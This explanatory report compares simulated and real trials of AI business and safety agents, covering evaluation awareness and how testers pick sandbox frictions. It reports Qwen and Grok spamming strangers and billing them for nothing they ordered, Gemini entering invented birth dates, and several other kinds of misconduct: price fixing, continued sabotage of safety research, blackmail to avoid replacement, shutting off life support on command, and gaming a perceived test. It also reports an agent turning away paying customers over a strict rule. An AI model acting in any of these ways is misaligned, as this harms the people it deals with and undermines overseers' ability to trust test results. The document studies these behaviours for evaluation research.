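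Even this trial was partly a sandbox. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. Only the customers were fully real, and they caused much of the trouble. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to sell dangerous items, but they talked it into giving out discount codes, retroactive price cuts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

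The agent also lost money without any persuasion from customers. It priced metal cubes below cost because it had not looked up what they cost. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic thought that better tools and prompts could fix many of these mistakes, and suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests.

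The same weakness appeared elsewhere. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One customer persuaded an agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet to include a "trust" score and a business score in every message. The agent seemed to prioritize those scores over profit, and it sold the customer credit for future purchases at happy-hour prices, which was in effect a loan on terrible terms. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another vending agent that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

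Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers but no office workers competing for free snacks. Its nearest equivalent is customers who demand refunds, and Opus 5 paid them almost nothing, the opposite error from giving too much away. The difference might come from more than a year of changes in models and prompts, or it might arise because a persistent person is harder to refuse than a simulated one. A developer who saw only the simulated results would probably worry that agents are too stingy and not notice that they can also be too generous.

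Later shops relied on the general public for customers. In 2026 Andon Labs signed a lease for a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations. After two weeks, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the start as a success. But high sales can come with high costs, and some people may have visited because an AI ran the café. When a reporter visited the company's AI-run store in San Francisco, it had no customers and was losing money fast, according to an article that Slashdot summarized in September. The company's two shops had opposite results, so a single real trial is a weak test of how well agents can run businesses.

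### Agents that had to find customers

Bottleneck Labs, another company that studies autonomous agents, tested an agent on an app business instead of a shop. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app with 61 users. It had $350, an unlocked computer and an email address.

The agent made some useful changes to the code and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Bot detectors kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta. It then tried to buy users from a testing service, but its bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken and the session for its other card had expired. When it logged back in, it used the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. A mock payment service that approves every card would have hidden these payment problems.

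The agent eventually decided to spend $99.50 on 50 testers and encourage them to pay for the app, in effect paying people to become customers. It also changed the price six times in the final twelve hours and ended by making the app free. Over the day, the app gained five new users and earned no revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. Most of that was presumably computing costs, since the agent's cash fell by only $99.50.

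Strangers also helped the agent. It asked the founder of a patient support group for permission to promote the app on the group's forum. When a bot check blocked the agent there, the founder agreed to post the message himself. A simulated stranger with no reason to be kind might have refused.

Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports 2,797 emails, 76 paid ad views, 11 genuine visitors and no customers. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Together the agents spent about $360 of their own money and $2,800 of Bottleneck Labs' money on computing. Computing averaged $400 per business, so most agents would probably have gone bankrupt before the time was up if they had paid for it themselves.

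In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the conditions. Each business received $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser and email. Agents could not send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

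Sign-up forms and terms of service stopped some agents and not others. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms on behalf of a business and filed 21 requests for human help. Gemini 4 Neon needed less help but twice entered invented birth dates, which Fable 5.2 refused to do. In a sandbox without sign-up forms, evaluators would not have seen Astra get stuck or Neon lie to get through.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable 5.2 made 11 of them, even though only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought anything. Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by people at about 4%.

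### First place without a sale

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. The losses below come from its figures for each business and the revenue from Faisal. Spending is the loss plus the revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

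GPT-6.2 Astra won because it spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. All three models lost money, so an agent that left all five accounts untouched would have beaten them.

Fable 5.2's funeral-program business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, at $338, and also the largest loss, at $503. Seventy-seven hours is too short to tell whether it was a bad business or a new one that had not yet recovered its advertising costs.

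Fable 5.2 would have finished first if 4% of its clicks had led to sales instead of 1.7%, assuming that the extra orders cost nothing to fill. Its 11 sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, revenue of roughly $1,640. Its average loss would then have been about $14 per business.

The existing ranking is also uncertain. Astra's losses ranged from $18 to $254 and Fable 5.2's from $95 to $503. The $113 gap between their averages has a standard error of about $88, so with five businesses each, chance could explain it. Astra's $167 lead over Gemini is more certain, with a standard error of about $54.

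Profit is a sensible measure for an owner who wants the agent that will lose the least money in three days, but measuring ability to run a business requires either a longer trial or a cost for inactivity. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and charges a daily fee that bankrupts an idle agent long before the year ends. Make Me a Million-Bench used real customers and real money but put no comparable pressure on agents to trade, so Vending-Bench 2 is more realistic in this respect, even though it is a simulation.

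### Does simulation overstate ability?

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 in Vending-Bench 2 and earned nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' trials. Much else differed between the settings, as the table shows, which limits the comparison.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend | Bottleneck Labs, seven businesses | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One simulated year | About a month | 72 hours | 77 hours |
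| Demand | Calculated by a program | Office staff | Agent had to find it | Agent had to find it |
| Advertising | Not needed | Not needed | A few ads, mass email | Google Ads, no unsolicited messages |
| Identity checks | None | Tools supplied | Accounts supplied, but email limits applied | Sign-up forms and terms of service |
| Refunds and discounts | Agent could refuse refunds | Agent gave discounts and free goods | No customers | Easy refunds required |
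| Human manipulation | None | Frequent | No customers | Few customers |
| Helpers | None | Staff restocked for a fee | Staff stopped two harmful runs | A person handled some tasks |
| Computing | Fees reported separately | Not a listed cost | Reported separately, about $2,800 | Cost not published |

The difference in duration accounts for much of the apparent gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated profit comes to about $25 a day, or $75 in 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer in the simulation, averaged $41 a day, which would be about $132 over the 77 hours of Make Me a Million-Bench. Profits also don't arrive evenly. A vending agent has to buy stock before it can sell any, and stock does not count toward its balance, so many simulated businesses that eventually succeeded would probably also show a loss after three days.

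The tasks differ just as much. Vending-Bench 2 gives the agent a machine, a location, a proven kind of product and a stream of passers-by. In the Bottleneck Labs and Make Me a Million-Bench trials, the agent had to think of something to sell and then persuade strangers to look at it. An agent could be excellent at buying and pricing soft drinks but not know how to advertise. Its simulation score would then be an accurate measure of its shopkeeping, but not of its business ability in general.

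Project Vend had the most similar task, since it also involved a small shop with customers nearby. But it lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model than the current leaders in Vending-Bench 2. We therefore can't infer from its failure how well GPT-6 Astra would run the same shop.

Some evidence points the other way. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came only 12th in Vending-Bench 2 because it bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Yet it made nearly all the sales in Make Me a Million-Bench. Its low simulated score may partly reflect its suspicion that it was being tested. Placing small orders may also matter less to a business that sells documents and personalized services than to one that sells cans.

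Real trials can understate ability too. In its first trial, GPT-5.6 Sol lost time to a card system that Bottleneck Labs had not tested properly. It also lost three hours when the computer ran out of memory and froze, though the agent's failure to detect the problem contributed to that delay. A company that deployed such an agent would fix the card system, and an employee could complete a bot check in seconds.

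The claim that simulation overstates agents' ability is plausible but unproven. The real trials show that finding customers, getting past sign-up checks and resisting persuasive people can each make an agent fail, and Vending-Bench 2 tests none of these properly. The trials don't show how much each one reduces performance, because no two of them differed in only one friction while keeping the model, task and duration the same. The comparison of solo and Arena balances comes closest to isolating one friction, but it took place entirely in simulation.

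### Misconduct toward real people

Agents mistreated real strangers as well as simulated suppliers. The models that lied to suppliers may have recognized a simulation, where lies harm nobody, but the strangers in Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven businesses were real. In that trial, Qwen 3.8 built a service that checked public software projects and emailed reports to their owners. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe delivers those itself. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell.

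Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and repeatedly sent them offers to rewrite their résumés. Some told it to stop, and one started a public thread to ask whether others were getting the same spam. After reaching its email limit, Grok also sent $81 worth of invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided every invoice, so the totals might otherwise have been higher.

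A missing friction in a sandbox can hide misconduct as well as encourage it. Both agents began sending false invoices as a workaround when their emails stopped. With a mock email service that accepted any number of messages, they could have kept spamming, and testers might never have learned that they would bill strangers.

It is unclear how often agents would do such things in ordinary deployment. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to start immediately and make as much money as they could, with almost no restrictions on how. Make Me a Million-Bench prohibited unsolicited messages and set rules for refunds and delivery. Faisal reports milder misconduct from it, mainly that Gemini invented birth dates and promised things it did not yet have. Either the rules or the newer models could explain the difference.

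## What agents do when they suspect the environment is simulated

If the agents that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 realized that the suppliers were fake, their lies are weak evidence of how they would treat real companies. Missing frictions can make an agent suspect that it is in a simulation, because in a real shop some payments take time to clear and some deliveries arrive late.

Simulation awareness is an agent's belief that its environment is not real, and evaluation awareness is its belief that someone is testing its behavior. The two often occur together, but an agent can have either without the other. For example, an agent buying chairs might think that the sellers are fake but that nobody will read its log. If the agent were given a real credit card, it might think that the sellers are real and that its employer is secretly checking its honesty.

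### Why the two beliefs bias a test differently

An agent that thinks nothing is real may act more recklessly than it would in deployment, so a test would overestimate its misconduct. An agent that thinks someone is judging it may behave better than usual, so a test would underestimate its misconduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, therefore measured the two beliefs separately. If each run has at most one dominant belief, the misconduct rate in a test is

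m = (1 − s − e) · m₀ + s · m_s + e · m_e

Here s is the share of runs in which the agent mainly thinks nothing is real, and e is the share in which it mainly thinks someone is judging it. The misconduct rates in those runs are m_s and m_e, and m₀ is the rate when the agent has neither belief. As an invented example, suppose m₀ is 10%, m_s is 30% and m_e is 2%. If s is 20% and e is 50%, the test measures 10% misconduct, which matches m₀ only because the effects of the two beliefs happen to cancel. Suppose the next version of the model acts the same way under each belief but is better at recognizing tests, so that s falls to 10% and e rises to 70%. Measured misconduct then falls to 6.4%, and the developer sees an improvement that won't exist in deployment.

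After models took unsanctioned actions against real people during a cybersecurity test, Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran eight recent models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and read the models' reasoning. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would stick to its intended goals. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time.

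Agents sometimes doubt real environments too. OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. A tester should therefore aim to match the rate of suspicion seen in deployment, which may not be zero.

### Cues that give a sandbox away

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. Early agents noticed they were in a simulation, and their reports showed which cues had revealed it. Habdank then corrected each one.

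| Cue | Correction |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero at the start because the plant had never run | Run the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over |
| Sensor timestamps counted up from zero | Use realistic calendar dates |
| Two readings in one shift had the same timestamp | Move the clock forward slightly with every tool call |
| Crew members had placeholder names | Use the names of living astronauts |
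| Sensor names and reporting conventions matched a known simulator | Use realistic equipment names and hide the conventions |
| An agent opened files outside its workspace and found test material | Restrict the agent to its workspace |

The first three cues all involve time. Real equipment has a history, and a second reading always takes time. A purchasing sandbox can have the same flaws if its sellers have no past orders, its shops confirm five purchases in the same second, or the account balance never falls. Adding delays and a running balance would make the costs more accurate and also remove some cues. But placeholder names and stray files are unrelated to friction, so an agent can recognize a sandbox even if every price and delay is right.

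Many tests have much more obvious cues. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that identified testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversation as signs of a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests from transcripts. The model relied largely on features such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py".

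Judging by the agents' reports alone, Habdank's corrections seemed to work. The reports used words like "simulation" in only three of 672 episodes, and none of the three claimed that the habitat was simulated. Such words were more common in the agents' recorded reasoning. Grok 4.7 used them there in 75% of episodes, nearly always in its first shift, compared with 8% for Grok 4.6. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 models were 34% for Luna, 20% for Sol and 3% for Astra. Counting words is a crude way to measure suspicion, however, because an agent can describe a plant as a modelled system without doubting that it is real, and can have doubts that it never writes down.

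Astra's 3% is far below the 89% in UK AISI's scenarios, though the two measures differ. Habdank counted words in the first six shifts, and UK AISI looked for statements about fabricated tool results throughout each run. The contrast still suggests that simulation awareness depends heavily on the environment as well as the model. A program with a consistent physical model ran the habitat, while a language model made up the tool results in the cybersecurity scenarios.

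### Suspicious tasks and suspicious environments

An agent can become suspicious even in a perfectly simulated office if the task itself is strange. An order for forty chairs is ordinary, but a supplier's offer of a secret bribe may look like a test even when the supplier is real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) calls this task-driven suspicion and distinguishes it from environment-driven suspicion, which comes from the setting.

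One study tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. It used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and tools for the model under test, and rebuilt Petri's environment to resemble Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. To separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task, the researchers took logs of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, summarized each task, and ran the same tasks in the imitation. They then showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one imitation, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than the 50% expected by chance. All three were better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the scenarios were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Most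 of the remaining suspicion therefore came from the tasks.

Even when the task itself makes agents suspicious, a test can still be representative if deployed agents get the same tasks, because they will have the same suspicions. But nobody knows how suspicious agents would be in a dangerous situation that hasn't yet occurred in deployment.

The models also mentioned tests without prompting. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Mentioning a test doesn't mean a model firmly believed it was in one, and models often went on to treat the work as real. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again when the model becomes suspicious. Counting only the final attempt would hide some of the earlier suspicion, so Souly and colleagues also counted all the attempts.

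UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models, and no unprompted sabotage in later tests of newer models. But when a model took over work in which earlier actions had already started to undermine the research, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none.

### Making tests harder to recognize

The simplest way to make a simulator more realistic is to check each of its actions with a realism filter, which scores the next message or tool result and triggers a revision if the score is too low. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method called critique refinement. At every step, the simulator drafts four possible actions and revises each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then picks the version that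 looks most like real use.

Researchers showed a copy of the tested model one test transcript and one real conversation and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is how often it chose the test. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

| Model | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
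| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The models still recognized most of the tests, partly because the comparison set consisted of ordinary chats, while many of the tests involved suspicious tasks. To compare sessions with the same task, the researchers re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from each user's first message and compared each copy with its original. They tried critique refinement and DISH, a method that runs the model inside a coding agent's real software. Even with the better method, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, meaning that these models picked out the real session more than four times in five. The older Claude models in the UK AISI study did much worse, so newer models may be better at spotting imitations, although the two studies used different transcripts and questions.

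Making a test more realistic can also change what it measures. For example, a test of whether an agent accepts a bribe could become a realistic chair purchase that no longer tests for bribery. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific purpose of the test in only 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When GPT-5.5 was both the critic and the model under test, the score for staying on topic fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

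Williams and colleagues started from real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They removed personal details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the model they were testing write the next reply. The table compares how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in traditional tests and in real use.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
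| A separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The rates in the simulated deployments were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The 5.38% were mostly people informally trying out the model or looking for help with schoolwork.

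An agent's next reply may include hundreds of tool calls, so the researchers needed another model to imitate the tools. They tested this on OpenAI employees' sessions with the company's coding agent, Codex. A checking model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little to work from. This rose to 49.5%, almost an even split, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. The original session also records when a service failed, so the simulator can repeat the failure. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misconduct, so a simulator that leaves them out could make an agent look better behaved than it is. GPT-5.4 served as both the simulator and the checker, and a stronger checker might have noticed more.

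A simulation that seems real to a model can still mispredict its behavior. A simulated deployment of GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The rate in real use, which the researchers checked only after fixing their prediction, was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, even though the simulation had looked sound because the model showed little awareness of being tested.

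### Do suspicious agents behave better or worse?

If simulation awareness makes agents reckless, more realistic environments should reduce misconduct. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar's tests of Gemini agents with Gram, a framework similar to Petri, fit this prediction. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. Removing a nudge also removes a reason to misbehave, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from realism.

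Prompts that encourage an agent to act independently can also make it suspect a test. In Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Gemini models worked on coding tasks in Google's real research code and had opportunities to pursue goals of their own. They sometimes did so when the prompt encouraged independent action or gave them a hidden goal, but not otherwise. Evaluation awareness was low, and usually came from the prompts that encouraged independence rather than from the environment. Removing those prompts therefore changes both the agent's encouragement to pursue its own goals and its suspicion that it is being tested.

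Critique refinement raised scores for worrying behavior in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered them in GPT-5.5, probably because the realistic tests presented different situations. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and had no human to turn to. The realistic tests usually provided someone it could contact. They also replaced blunt requests for harm, which Sonnet refused, with harmful steps inside routine work, which Sonnet more often carried out. Behavior could therefore have changed even if the models' beliefs about whether the environment was simulated had stayed the same.

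*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) directly compared suspicious and unsuspicious runs. The benchmark has eleven tasks in which an innocent instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as an order to mix two liquids that turn out to be bleach and acid. Six models faced each task in six settings. They gave a single answer or plan in four settings and controlled a robot step by step in the other two. The overall rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% when the models only advised on an imagined robot to 47% when they operated a simulated arm.

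Early versions of the benchmark presented the hazard immediately, and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks first. In the final version, among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, models voiced suspicion in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. All three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they were suspicious. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without.

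Differences between the settings could explain much of this gap, which might otherwise suggest that evaluation awareness improves behavior. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 20% of single-answer episodes and 70% of step-by-step ones, whether or not it is suspicious. If it voices suspicion at the rates above, most of its suspicious episodes come from the safer, single-answer settings. With twice as many single-answer episodes as step-by-step ones, as in *SayDo*, 27% of suspicious episodes would be unsafe, compared with 38% of the others. That is close to DeepSeek's actual gap, even though suspicion has no effect in this example. Comparing suspicious episodes with the others within each setting would avoid this problem.

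Evaluation awareness can also make an agent behave worse if it misjudges what the test rewards. In one episode with bleach and acid, DeepSeek concluded that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

In Habdank's habitat, whether Grok 4.7 called the environment a simulation didn't predict what it did. The agents received messages arguing that they should switch off life support. When the system prompt presented these messages as the agent's own orders, all six agents complied, and five of them had mentioned a simulation beforehand. When it presented them as a peer's messages, none of the six complied, although five had also mentioned a simulation. The source of the messages mattered more. But since nearly every agent mentioned a simulation, these runs don't show how an agent without that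 suspicion would have behaved.

The best-known earlier comparison is in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study in which models could blackmail people to avoid being replaced. The researchers told Claude to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. It misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. The study helped draw attention to evaluation awareness, but its models are now old. Anthropic (2026) has since run new simulations with frontier models from six companies.

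### Did Claude Opus 4.6 think it was playing a game?

Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices and exploited its rivals in Vending-Bench. To explain this, Andon Labs researchers said the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, and noted that models can misbehave when they believe this, according to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model's own words support the idea that it recognized the simulation. Claude World reports that it planned in "in-game time" and referred to the end-of-year notice as "the simulation".

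This evidence doesn't show that the model's belief that it was in a simulation caused the misconduct. The model was told to do whatever it took to make money, and that instruction alone could explain the price fixing. In June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly, Andon Labs offered another explanation, suggesting that training had rewarded bad behavior and that models find ways to justify it to themselves. If so, "it's only a game" could be an excuse for something the model would have done anyway.

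Other models sent false invoices to real people, though they might have believed their targets were fake. Andon Labs' first explanation remains plausible for Opus 4.6, but testing it would require running the same model with the same instructions in versions of the game that seem more or less real.

### Changing what the agent believes

Even in a single setting, suspicion and good behavior can have a common cause. A blatant invitation to commit fraud might make an agent both suspicious and more likely to refuse. More careful reasoning might help an agent notice both the test and the danger.

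What agents say is also an incomplete record of what they suspect. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models in Habdank's study returned no reasoning, so nobody could count their suspicions. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted mentions as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and a model's ability to spot a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. For Mythos 5, the figures were 2% and 45%, so it may often have suspected a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six open-weight models and found that each had some layers that distinguished tests from deployment. However, a model may have this information without using it. Habdank cites research on open-weight models in which voiced awareness had only a limited effect on behavior.

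A tester can better estimate how suspicion affects behavior by randomly varying a cue while keeping the task the same. In an invented example, half the runs have a frozen clock and half a moving one, and the frozen clock raises voiced suspicion from 5% to 30% of runs and misconduct from 8% to 13%. If the clock affects behavior only through suspicion, becoming suspicious raises an agent's chance of misconduct by 5/0.25, or 20 percentage points. If agents voice only half of their suspicions, the true increase in suspicion is 50 points and the effect is 10 points, so counting only voiced suspicion doubles the estimated effect.

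The assumption about the clock could easily be wrong. A frozen clock also removes deadlines, which could change an agent's behavior even if it suspected nothing. A cue with no practical use, such as the crew's names, is a better choice. Telling the agent that the environment is simulated is less reliable because, as with stated payoffs, the agent may not believe it or may take it as permission to be careless.

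Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*, though not to study suspicion. They gave 23 models opportunities for misconduct in 11 environments, collecting more than 600,000 samples. Each environment had 12 features that they varied randomly and independently, so they could estimate the effect of each one. They measured these effects as odds ratios, so a rise in the misconduct rate from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%.

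The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. The calendar date, the amount of irrelevant background material, and hints that a human would review the agent's actions had less effect. Such details may matter less than instructions, at least in these environments. But the effects were averages, so if a hint of human review made some agents more careful and others suspicious enough to stop taking the task seriously, the two reactions could have partly canceled out.

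## How to find out which frictions a test needs

Varying the features of an environment at random, as UK AISI did to study misconduct, can also show which frictions a sandbox needs. It works best as part of a longer procedure:

1. Name the deployment result to predict, such as the share of chair orders that arrive correct and on time, or the average spending per order.
2. List the frictions that could affect this result. Logs, bills and complaints from earlier deployments are good places to look.
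3. Run the agent in the sandbox with each friction switched on and off.
4. Use the sandbox to forecast the result, then compare the forecast with field data.

Finding out which frictions a test needs starts with choosing the result to measure, because a friction can matter for one result and not for another. A delivery fee changes how much a company spends on an order of chairs but not whether the chairs arrive. Field data are also necessary, because switching frictions on and off in a sandbox only measures the effects of simulated ones. An agent might ignore an unrealistic price in the sandbox but respond to a real one.

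### Eight versions of the chair task

Suppose testers want to know whether three frictions affect an agent's success in ordering chairs: a visible price for each action, tools that sometimes fail, and no reset, so a mistaken order stays in place and uses up money. A factorial design tests every combination, which takes eight versions of the sandbox. The success rates below are invented.

| Visible price | Tool failures | No reset | Success |
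|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 90% |
| on | off | off | 88% |
| off | on | off | 80% |
| off | off | on | 86% |
| on | on | off | 78% |
| on | off | on | 84% |
| off | on | on | 60% |
| on | on | on | 58% |

The main effect of a friction is the average success rate with it minus the average without it. For tool failures, this is

(80 + 78 + 60 + 58)/4 − (90 + 88 + 86 + 84)/4 = 69 − 87 = −18 percentage points

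Two frictions interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Here, tool failures lower the success rate by 10 points when the sandbox resets and by 26 when it doesn't, a difference of 16 points. This could happen if the agent resends orders after a lost reply and the duplicates use up the budget for later orders. Someone who tested each friction alone would find drops of 2, 10 and 4 points and predict 74% success with all three, but the actual rate is 58%.

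The visible price lowers success by only 2 points, but it might halve the agent's spending. Testers should therefore calculate the effects separately for each result they want to predict.

The design is efficient because every run contributes to every main effect. With 50 runs of each version, or 400 in total, the main effect of tool failures has a standard error of about 4 points. The interaction has a standard error of about 8 points, so a 16-point interaction is barely detectable.

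Each additional friction doubles the number of versions, and twelve would require 4,096. In their experiment on misconduct, Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this by choosing the value of each feature at random and fitting the formula

P = σ(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here P is the chance of misconduct, σ is the S-shaped function from earlier, b is the starting level for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. The formula has no terms for interactions between features, so a tester who suspects an interaction has to add a term for it.

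Rare behavior creates another problem. The researchers' first environments typically produced no misconduct, so they had to modify the environments until some appeared. Suppose a tester modifies a sandbox with a tight budget until fraud appears, then loosens the budget and sees less fraud. Some of that drop would probably follow any change, because the tester had picked a version that happened to produce a lot of fraud. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

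### Frictions that leave the ranking unchanged

Now suppose the testers run the same eight versions with three agents. The table gives invented averages.

| Agent | No tool failures | Tool failures | Reset | No reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 69% | 84% | 72% |
| B | 83% | 67% | 76% | 74% |
| C | 70% | 54% | 66% | 58% |

Tool failures lower every agent's score by 16 to 18 points without changing the ranking, so a company that only wants to pick the best agent could leave them out. Removing the reset lowers A's score much more than B's and puts B first, so the same company needs a sandbox without resets. A company that wants to know how many orders will fail needs both frictions.

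Real agents also differ in which frictions hurt them. In *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act in simulated physical environments, Gemini kept more of its successes when actions had random outcomes than when interruptions changed the task. A small Qwen model kept a larger share of its successes under interruptions than leading models did. However, each model's share covers only the tasks it had solved without disturbances, and the tasks Qwen solved may have been easier.

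### Measures of predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well test results forecast results in deployment. The best way to measure it depends on the decision a company has to make.

For choosing between agents, a common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's rank in the sandbox and its rank in the field. Suppose five agents finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the sandbox and have ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the field. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

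This measure counts a swap between two nearly equal agents the same as a swap between a good agent and a bad one. *SimFoundry* (2026), a robotics paper, also uses mean maximum rank violation, which reflects how far apart the swapped agents really are. For each agent, it takes the largest real performance gap between that agent and any agent the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps across all agents. Suppose five agents, listed from best to worst in the sandbox, succeed 79%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 60% of the time in the field. The gaps are 1, 1, 0, 20 and 20 points, and the average is 8.4. Almost all of that average comes from the swap between the two worst agents, which wouldn't matter to a company that buys only the best one.

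Forecasting profit or failure requires accurate success rates as well as an accurate ranking of agents. Suppose a company makes $10 on each successful order and loses $30 on each failure. At a 90% success rate it gains $6 per order on average, and at 70% it loses $2. If a sandbox overstates every agent's success rate by 20 points, its rank correlation with real results is still perfect, but the company could deploy an agent that loses money.

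Agents' ranks are usually easier to predict than their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) predicted agents' full benchmark results from a selection of tasks. In one version of the test, the rank correlation averaged 0.91 across eight benchmarks, but the predictions explained only 74% of the variation in scores. The selected tasks came from the same benchmarks as the full results, so these figures probably overstate how well ranks or scores would carry over to deployment.

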